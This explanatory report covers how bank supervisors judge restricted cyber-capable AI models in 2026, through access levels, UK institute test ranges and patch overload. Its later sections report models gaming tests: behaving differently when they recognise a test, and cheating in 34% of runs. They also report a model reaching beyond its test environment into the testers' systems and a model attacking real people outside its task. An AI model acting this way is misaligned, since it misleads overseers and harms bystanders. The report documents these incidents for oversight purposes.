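# How regulators defend financial systems against AI models they cannot test

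## Banks, their supervisors and the restricted AI models of 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to organisations it had chosen. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, soon restricted its own cybersecurity models in much the same way. Banks depend on software for nearly everything they do, so the public authorities that oversee them had to prepare for attackers who might one day have similar models. Most of those authorities could not try Mythos Preview themselves.

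Mythos Preview is a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Frontier models matter to financial authorities when they can materially affect cyber attack or defence.

### Supervisors and the software of finance

A central bank issues a country's money, sets its interest rates and lends to commercial banks that run short of cash. It usually also runs or oversees the system banks use to settle payments with one another. A supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks and other financial firms operate safely. In many countries, including the United Kingdom, the supervisor is part of the central bank. In the euro area, the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks directly.

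Supervisors set how much capital a bank must hold, study its accounts, send in inspectors and can order changes. Technology is a growing part of their work. They normally ask a bank to show that it has tested its software line by line, and check whether the answer is convincing, rather than doing the testing themselves. Even in ordinary times, they therefore rely on others for much of what they know about technical threats.

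Many large banks still keep their accounts on decades-old programs, because replacing a ledger that runs day and night is costly and can go badly wrong. Banks also buy the same operating systems, databases and cloud services, and their programmers build on the same open-source components, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. A single flaw in such a component can therefore be present in many banks' systems at once.

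Finally, the systems connect to each other. A salary payment may pass through the employer's bank, a messaging network, a settlement system and the employee's bank. The shared systems for payment, clearing and settlement are called financial market infrastructure, and most financial firms cannot do business for long without them.

### How a flaw becomes an attack

Before showing a bank's website, a customer's device checks a certificate, a digital document that proves the site belongs to the bank. The code for this check usually comes from a ready-made library, such as wolfSSL, which runs on billions of devices. In May, Anthropic reported in a progress update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL that would let an attacker forge certificates. The attacker could then put up a copy of the bank's website that looked genuine, and customers would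 type their passwords into it.

The flaw in the wolfSSL library is a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to break into or disrupt a system, and Mythos Preview built one for this flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch, but it protects only those who install it. Banks normally test a patch before installing it on their own systems, since a faulty update could itself stop payments.

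By long-standing custom, people who find a software vulnerability tell the maker privately and publish the details 90 days after the discovery, or around 45 days after a patch comes out if the maker finishes one sooner. The delay gives users a chance to update and adds to the defenders' time buffer, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in attacks.

The custom offers little protection if attackers find the same flaw independently during those 90 days. A public patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. That work used to take skill and patience. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes in one of Anthropic's tests to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

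No bank can remove every flaw in time, so supervisors also care about operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep essential services running, or restore them quickly, when its systems fail or come under attack. If the bank in the example has to take its website down, its resilience depends on whether the customer can still pay the rent by card, by telephone or at a branch, and on how many hours pass before the site is back.

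### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic made its announcement on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning; the company had not built it specifically for hacking. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and often used to run firewalls, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line some five million times without catching it.

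The same skill is useful to both defenders and thieves. Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it first needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon. It therefore chose a restricted release, in which a developer gives a model only to chosen organisations. The aim was to let the makers of important software fix it before attackers had comparable tools.

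The partners in Project Glasswing used Anthropic's model to find and fix weaknesses in their own code and systems. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners agreed to share information with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

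Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The main difficulty was now checking and repairing them, and the industry was already behind on repairs. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and told their maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws. Only 75 had patches, partly because the 90-day period still had weeks to run. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The counts are uncertain because the model made the first estimate of severity itself. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated high or critical and found that about 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating.

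At one partner bank, the model also helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an intruder took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many came from power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

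Everyone else had to wait for patches. The access gap is the difference between those who can use a restricted model and those who cannot. It can exist between firms, supervisors or countries.

### The spring meetings in Washington

Finance ministries took up the gap within days. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank held their 2026 spring meetings for central bankers, finance ministers and others from 13 to 18 April. The week before, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called in the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks, along with the chair of the Federal Reserve, to discuss what Mythos Preview had revealed. Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned before the meetings opened that the global monetary system was not ready for the risks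 from AI.

Journalists disagreed about how much Mythos dominated the week. *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times account published in The Irish Times, reports that concern about the model dominated the discussions. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) puts the war in the Middle East and the accompanying energy shock first, with Mythos as an added source of dread. Both accounts agree that a model few people outside the United States had used was suddenly a leading topic among the world's financial officials.

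Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. He called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us" and said regulators would have to assess the threat quickly. But the Irish Times reported that most European regulators had not been able to test the model, and some complained that they had not been kept informed. Some US authorities were thought to have access. An executive at a large European bank said the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

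Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for acting responsibly but saw no governance framework for such models. Bailey said that rules that come too early may miss their target or distort the technology, but that if they come too late "things can get out of control".

### OpenAI's cyber models and Daybreak

The same week, OpenAI said it was sharing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model with a limited number of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

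Unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained mainly to refuse less often, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more skilled than the ordinary GPT-5.5, which was already public. OpenAI's three levels of access therefore differed more in what the model would do than in how skilled it was. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a request to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model refused, the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target, and GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it.

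Later in May OpenAI brought these levels together in a programme called Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described as more open than Anthropic's arrangement but still carefully restricted. In August OpenAI split the programme into Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red, which adds models trained specially for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the first new model in the Red tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model it was built on. Those figures again measure willingness to comply, but OpenAI had now also trained the restricted model to be better at certain tasks, such as finding unknown flaws.

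### General release, and the position in December 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, to the general public. When classifiers, which are separate AI systems, detect a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for a public release of such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It now considered its safeguards sufficient, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made some progress towards a general way around them. A supervisor who had planned for a long restriction would have had to revise that plan within days.

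Soon afterwards a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend both models for a time. Anthropic now offers their successors under a similar division. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) confirms that the two are again one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the public version is available on its paid plans, with many cybersecurity requests still going to weaker models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the other version is limited to vetted organisations in cyber defence and the life sciences.

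OpenAI's models follow the same pattern. On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with stronger protections, even though it was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines a model at this level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced the specialised GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and at first gave it only to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

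| Developer | Public, with safeguards on cyber work | Restricted to approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |

A supervisor can buy access to Fable 5.2 like anyone else, but the safeguards hide much of what the supervisor would most want to examine.

The restriction is looser than it was in April. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this as much less risky. In October, the company began accepting applications for access instead of issuing invitations. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security teams and individual researchers can apply for a basic tier of Mythos access and should get a decision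 in about two days. The highest tier is for testing critical systems, such as the infrastructure for transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Government teams may also apply, but by default approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems.

The developer still decides who qualifies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because access to models now counts alongside talent, data and infrastructure. With each new restricted model, supervisors outside the first group of users may be back where they were in April. They have to decide how banks should prepare for a tool that they may know only from other people's accounts, and consider what happens to competition when only some banks or countries can search their systems with it. Both depend on which policies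 are open to an authority that knows so little about the tool.

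## What a supervisor can know about a model it cannot test

A supervisor without access to a restricted model can still learn about it by reading what the developer publishes, questioning the banks that have the model and studying tests that other public bodies have run. But other people have chosen what to ask the model, and the supervisor sees only the answers they pass on. A supervisor "cannot test" a model if it cannot give the model tasks it has chosen and see the full results. By this definition, a supervisor that buys Claude Fable 5.2 can test that model but not Claude Mythos 5.2.

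### Levels of access

| Level of access | What the supervisor learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public claims only | What the developer chose to publish about the model's abilities and safeguards | Failed attempts, unpublished results and details of flaws that have no patch yet |
| Private briefing | Details too dangerous to publish, and answers to some questions | Whether the developer's examples are typical |
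| Another body's test results | How the model did on a fixed task, according to someone who does not sell it | How it would do on other tasks, including attacks on banks' own systems |
| Reports from banks that use the model | What it finds in real banking software, and how long repairs take | The state of banks without the model, and what a skilled attacker could do with it |
| Supervised testing | Results on tasks the supervisor sets, while the developer or a testing body runs the model | How the developer trained the model, and anything the supervisor did not think to ask |
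| Full inspection | How the model behaves without safeguards, its internal workings and its training records | Who else has a similar model, and what the next version will do |

Only supervised testing and full inspection let the supervisor choose the task a model is given. But reports from banks are more useful than either for some purposes, such as finding out whether a bank has installed last month's patches, which a supervisor cannot learn from a model's internal workings.

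In late April, German supervisors knew little about the model beyond public claims. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told Reuters on 29 April that the banks he had met were acutely aware of the threat. But without access, Becker reported, they could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Theurer's complaint was about the banks' lack of access, but it also meant that his own staff had no bank to ask for test results. He also warned that companies without the technology could come to depend on help from the state.

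The following month, Anthropic agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks privately at the request of Bailey, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, according to *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026). The company reportedly planned to demonstrate weaknesses that the model had found in the global financial system. The article relies on a Financial Times report, and neither Anthropic nor the Board commented publicly.

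Such a briefing could be very useful for defence. A central bank that hears of an unpatched flaw in payment software can warn the operator and watch for attempts to exploit it. The briefing is less useful for judging how dangerous the model is. A demonstration shows successes, and officials do not see how many attempts failed, how much the company's staff helped or whether a cheaper tool would have found the same flaw. They can ask the company about these things but cannot check its answers.

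Institutions can also lose access to a model, as happened under the US export-control order. Some EU institutions had joined Anthropic's programme before they lost access to its latest models, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole. A supervisor that relied on those institutions' reports would have lost its source of new findings.

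### A supervisor whose largest bank has the model

The distinctions are harder to apply when a supervisor has no access to the model but its country's largest bank does. The supervisor can normally require the bank to hand over a list of the flaws the model found, with the severity of each and the time it took to repair. This may be all the supervisor needs for that bank.

A bank's report of the flaws a model found in its systems is a poor guide to the model's abilities. If the bank reports a dozen serious flaws, its software may be unusually good, its staff may be new to the model, or they may have searched only the systems that worried them least. The supervisor cannot tell which without the full record of the searches. The bank also has reason to be careful about what it writes down, since the supervisor can penalise it. Finally, the bank gives the model its source code and takes care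 not to break anything, while most attackers do not have the code and may not mind what they break.

The supervisor could go further by writing the tasks itself and sending staff to watch the bank run them. It would then, in effect, be testing the model. But Anthropic's approval normally covers only the applicant's own systems, so the bank could not run the model against a smaller competitor or the national settlement system. The supervisor could therefore test the model against one bank's systems but not against those of other banks, which are probably less well prepared.

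The supervisor also cannot easily share what it learns this way. In a letter to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that the Bank of England's assessment drew partly on its supervision of individual firms, and that the Bank could not publish the details. A foreign supervisor whose banks run the same software would see only the general conclusion.

### The UK institute's simulated attacks

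The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and published its results in April. Several authorities have since relied on those results.

The AI Security Institute's main test of Claude Mythos Preview was a cyber range, a practice network that a person or a model can attack without harming anyone. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes this range, "The Last Ones", as a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that starts with exploring the network and ends with control of all of it. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

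Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the range on average, or about 11 steps, according to the European Systemic Risk Board. In the institute's results, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, which it did in three of its ten attempts. The range tests whether a model can combine dozens of skills. The institute also tested single skills with shorter puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

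Ten attempts are not many. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly have produced three successes. The average number of steps is firmer evidence, because every attempt contributes to it. Nor is a low success rate reassuring in itself, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 30% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be

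1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

"The Last Ones" had no defenders. On a real network, the first failure might alert defenders, so the attempts would not be independent.

The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so someone who used more tokens might get further than the institute did.

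The April figures were out of date within about five weeks. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, luck alone could explain a rise from three to six. But the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a second range that the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. That range includes the kind of systems that run industrial machinery.

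The institute has also shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster estimate, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Someone planning two years ahead would expect an eightfold increase at the slower rate and about a 34-fold increase at the faster one.

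On 1 December the institute published results from a harder range, which it had built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

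Twelve successes in 12 attempts leave much less room for luck, and suggest a true success rate of at least about 74% under the conditions of the test. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute expects to test other developers' models, but for now a supervisor worried about Mythos 5.2 has no comparable figure for it.

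### Anthropic's count and Epoch AI's review

Anthropic's own evidence consisted largely of counts. By 22 May it had used Mythos Preview to flag 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, a figure that Bailey cited in his letter. Human reviewers had by then checked fewer than 8% of them, all from the group that the model had rated high or critical, so the share of false alarms among the rest could be quite different.

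Even if every candidate were real, the total would be hard to interpret because it depends on how much software Anthropic searched and how much computing power it used. The total comes without a count of the flaws that an older model or an ordinary scanning tool would have found with the same effort, so there is nothing to compare it with. A bank also needs to know which flaws are in software it runs and whether an outsider could reach them.

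In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. The count of 23,019 concerns finding flaws, where the evidence was weaker. The institute's ranges mainly test the ability to exploit weaknesses and move through a network. A supervisor could therefore have doubted the count and still had good reason to worry about the model.

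Since then, evidence about finding flaws has come from outside Anthropic. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne gave AI much of the credit. But companies also fix more flaws when they assign more people to the work, so the figures do not show how many of the fixes were due to AI, let alone to one model.

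Supervisors also need to check how many of their sources are independent, because two authorities that agree may be relying on the same tests. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board judged that data on real-world use were limited but that the available evidence was broadly consistent. Its performance figures came from the UK institute. Bailey's letter also cited the institute's work, along with Anthropic's count.

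### From a test result to an attack on a bank

The inference from these results to serious harm at a bank has five premises.

1. A model can carry out a long attack on a simulated network without human help.
2. It can do the same on a real network that people are defending.
3. It can do so reliably and without attracting attention.
4. Attackers can obtain such a model and afford to run it.
5. The bank cannot contain the damage or restore its services in time.

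The institute's tests directly support only the claim about simulated networks. In his letter of 9 July, Bailey gave reasons to doubt that the next three claims were true yet. He wrote that success against simulated targets did not by itself show that a model could reliably attack well-defended real ones. The most advanced models still seemed to struggle to work reliably, persistently and covertly in harder conditions. They could also be expensive to use at scale, and developers restricted the most powerful versions to trusted partners.

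Bailey then warned against relying on any of this. Models had overcome earlier limits faster than many experts expected, and the safeguards on public models were not fully reliable. Experts also expected the same abilities to spread, including through open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

Evidence since July bears on both parts of his letter. The gap between simulated and real targets has narrowed. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the AI Security Institute said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy had better defences, although nobody was watching it.

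Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems during security tests. Most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). These cases make an attack on a carelessly run firm credible, but they are weak evidence that a model could get into a large bank with a security team on duty all night.

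The 12 successes on Zero Energy suggest that reliability has improved a great deal, at least on a practice network. Lack of stealth has been the most persistent limitation. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre described the AI-driven attacks it was seeing as noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might make stealth a priority (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But those attacks mostly relied on cheap models, so they do not show how quietly a frontier model could work if someone told it to.

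Of the reasons for comfort, the high cost of an attack has weakened the most. An attacker who could get through Zero Energy for $50 would not need rich backers. That figure covers only one successful run on a prepared network, but the National Cyber Security Centre also found that the tools attackers now use are cheap to run in large numbers.

Access is a stronger barrier, though an imperfect one. The public version of GPT-6 Astra has the safeguards that the institute switched off, so an attacker would have to get around them or wait for a similarly capable open-weight model. Some attackers already buy access to models from illegal resellers.

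No test of a model can show whether a break-in would do lasting harm, because that depends on the bank's backups and on how failures spread between banks.

In September this year the expected rise in attacks had not appeared, and on 3 November experts still saw no increase in exploitation to match the number of flaws that companies were finding. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. These reports are consistent because, according to Martin, the new attacks exploited only known kinds of weakness. Attackers were using AI to look for old mistakes, such as a forgotten key, faster and more thoroughly than before.

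So the first clear rise in AI-assisted attacks came largely from hacking software originally made to test defences, combined with inexpensive open models. It did not depend on secret flaws that only a restricted model could find. A supervisor could have tested many of these tools itself, but might have overlooked them if it had concentrated on getting access to Project Glasswing.

The restricted models still matter. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It is sensible for a supervisor to treat the threat to poorly defended firms as already present, and the threat to well-defended banks as plausible but not yet publicly demonstrated.

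### What supervisors were asking before April

Reports from banks are useful only if somebody asks for them, and shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, most financial authorities were not asking. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Only two in ten authorities described their use of AI as advanced, compared with four in ten financial firms.

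Of the 120 authorities that answered a question about data, 24% collected information on how the industry used AI, 34% planned to start within two years, and 43% had no plans to. Only 13% collected data on AI-related cyber risks and defences, which is more relevant to a supervisor worried about Mythos.

The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so it cannot show how supervisors reacted to the model. Some reacted quickly; according to Becker, European Central Bank supervisors were questioning banks about their preparedness by late April.

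Participation was voluntary, and the authorities assessed themselves. Those more interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, in which case the true position would be worse. Only two authorities were in North America, where the leading developers are, and 61% of the authorities were in emerging and developing economies. The share with advanced use was 33% in rich countries and 10% elsewhere, so the overall average describes neither group well.

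The figure for advanced use covers tasks such as watching markets for misconduct, and an authority could be good at that without having anyone who could judge a hacking test. The authorities seemed aware of the shortage, as nearly eight in ten chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments as a priority. At the launch, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said that authorities in emerging economies often lacked the data and skills to make AI part of their work (Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026)). Direct access to Mythos would have helped few of them without specialists to use it.

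### What access would leave unsettled

Even a well-staffed supervisor with full access would find that its test results go out of date. Mythos Preview improved under the same name within weeks, and by November Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed attempt. If a supervisor took six months to design, run and approve a test, attackers might by then have no reason to use the model it had tested.

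A failed test also proves less than a successful one. When the April version of Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial systems that were the range's main focus. The AI Security Institute warned at the time that this failure did not show the model was bad at attacking such systems.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. On 2 December the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 that the institute tested very often considered that it might be in a test. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is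 learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Anthropic has measured the same thing by examining the internal workings of its models during behavioural tests. In 43% of the test records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. But Anthropic published little about how the model's choices changed, which is the main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

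One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to do so. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1. This change was chosen as the most revealing one from earlier work, and the paper calls its results very tentative.

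How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the supervisor wants to know. Zero Energy measured what a model can do when someone orders it to attack. Recognising the test would spoil that result only if the model held back, and the Astra models plainly did not hold back much. A bank that lets a model work inside its own systems worries instead about how the model will behave when nobody seems to be checking. If the model behaves better in tests than at work, its test results would falsely reassure the bank and its supervisor.

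Scores can also overstate a model's ability, because models sometimes cheat. The AI Security Institute once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Anyone who reads a pass rate needs to know whether the testers looked for cheating.

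Testing can be dangerous as well. In July, during one of the institute's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently did the same in later simulations of the incident, reasoning on bad grounds that its targets were part of the simulation, and that tests of other developers' models gave similar results. A central bank that tried out such a model near a live payment system could cause the incident it was trying to prevent. The bank would need an isolated copy of the system and people who knew how to keep the model inside it.

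Even a perfect test would give supervisors information only about the model. According to Bailey, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how the technology develops, how soon criminals get it, and how quickly and thoroughly firms improve at finding and fixing their own vulnerabilities. Supervisors can already check firms' fixes using their ordinary powers, without access to any restricted model.

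## How faster discovery of software flaws could disrupt the whole financial system

A bank that repairs its software too slowly mainly endangers itself and its customers. The delay can threaten the wider financial system if many banks fall behind at once, or if the flaw is in a system they all need. Systemic cyber risk is the risk that cyber incidents impair the whole financial system, not only the firms attacked.

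The amount of money lost is a poor guide to whether an incident is systemic. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). A theft of that size could ruin a firm, but other firms can carry on as long as payments and settlement still work. A two-day outage of a country's main payment system could do more damage to the financial system, even if nobody stole anything.

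In its July note, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) distinguishes systematic from systemic risk. The risk is systematic when many firms suffer separate attacks, and systemic when those attacks together impair the financial system. Enough separate attacks can become systemic, because financial stability has depended on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping.

### The ESRB's argument

The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) starts from the likelihood that frontier AI models will find many more serious flaws in widely used software. People seldom found such flaws in the past, so banks could deal with each one as it came.

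The time buffer is also getting shorter. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a usable exploit, and the ESRB says a model can now do it in minutes or hours. A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, which can create what the July note calls "unpatchable time windows", when someone has an exploit before a firm can test and install the patch.

A bank normally fixes its most urgent software flaws first. If too many urgent patches arrive together, it must either leave some flaws unfixed for longer or test the patches less and risk breaking its own systems.

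Because banks share so much technology, attackers who can exploit one flaw may be able to use it against dozens of firms. The ESRB is most concerned about financial market infrastructure, because a bank that loses its usual settlement system may have no other system to use.

In the last step, people who see several banks' services fail, or one bank's services fail repeatedly, may lose confidence and move their money somewhere they think is safer. The ESRB concludes that there is not yet a fully effective way to contain these risks.

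The steps do not have to happen in this order. A faulty patch can stop many banks at once without any attacker, and an attacker can do a lot of damage with a flaw that has been public for years.

### More patches than a bank can test

Developers are fixing more software flaws than before, but a bank's testing work won't necessarily grow at the same rate. One update can contain hundreds of fixes, and the bank tests the update as a whole.

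Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank used to receive 40 critical patches a month and could fully test 50, but now receives 100. If it keeps testing every patch fully, the backlog grows by 50 a month. If it switches to a quicker test, it can clear all 100, but each patch is more likely to cause an outage.

| | Full testing | Quick testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patches cleared each month | 50 | 100 |
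| Patches waiting after six months | 300 | 0 |
| Chance that a patch causes an outage | 0.2% | 1% |
| Expected outages each month | 0.1 | 1 |

With full testing the bank can expect an outage about every ten months, and with quick testing about every month.

Which policy is better depends on how dangerous the waiting patches are. Quick testing costs an extra 0.9 outages a month. With 300 patches waiting, full testing would lead to the same number of break-ins if each missing patch had a 0.3% chance per month of letting an attacker in:

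0.9 ÷ 300 = 0.003.

If a break-in does ten times as much harm as an outage, the policies are equally bad at a chance of 0.03%. At the end of the first month, when only 50 patches are waiting, that threshold is 0.18%. A bank that was right to test every patch fully in January could therefore be wrong to keep doing so in June, even if no single flaw had become more dangerous.

The example is too pessimistic because it treats all patches as equally urgent. A sensible bank installs the most urgent ones first, so the flaws that remain unpatched are less dangerous than average. It can also hire more testers, automate some of the tests or disconnect a vulnerable system from the internet until the patch is ready. But ranking flaws by urgency is not fully reliable, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The European Systemic Risk Board expects AI models to be good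 at finding such combinations.

So the overload is plausible but not inevitable. Small banks, with fewer specialists, are likely to reach it first.

### CrowdStrike and outages without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. The European Systemic Risk Board cites the failure as an example of how disruption in underlying technology can affect finance. It says the failure is widely considered the largest operational incident in history, with estimated costs of more than $5 billion for America's Fortune 500 companies alone.

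CrowdStrike's customers had installed its software to protect themselves from attackers. Nobody attacked them that day, and the security software itself did the damage.

The CrowdStrike update differs somewhat from the patching example because it added new signs of attack for the company's software to detect, rather than repairing a vulnerability. It also reached customers automatically, so even a bank with excellent testing could not test it first. The case is better evidence that one supplier's mistake can stop many firms than that banks will break their own systems by hurrying.

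Rushing to install patches makes a supplier's mistake more dangerous. When banks install a patch over several weeks, the first bank to have trouble can warn the others. If fear of attack makes them all install it on the same night, any fault in it will affect them all at once.

### Twenty banks and one shared component

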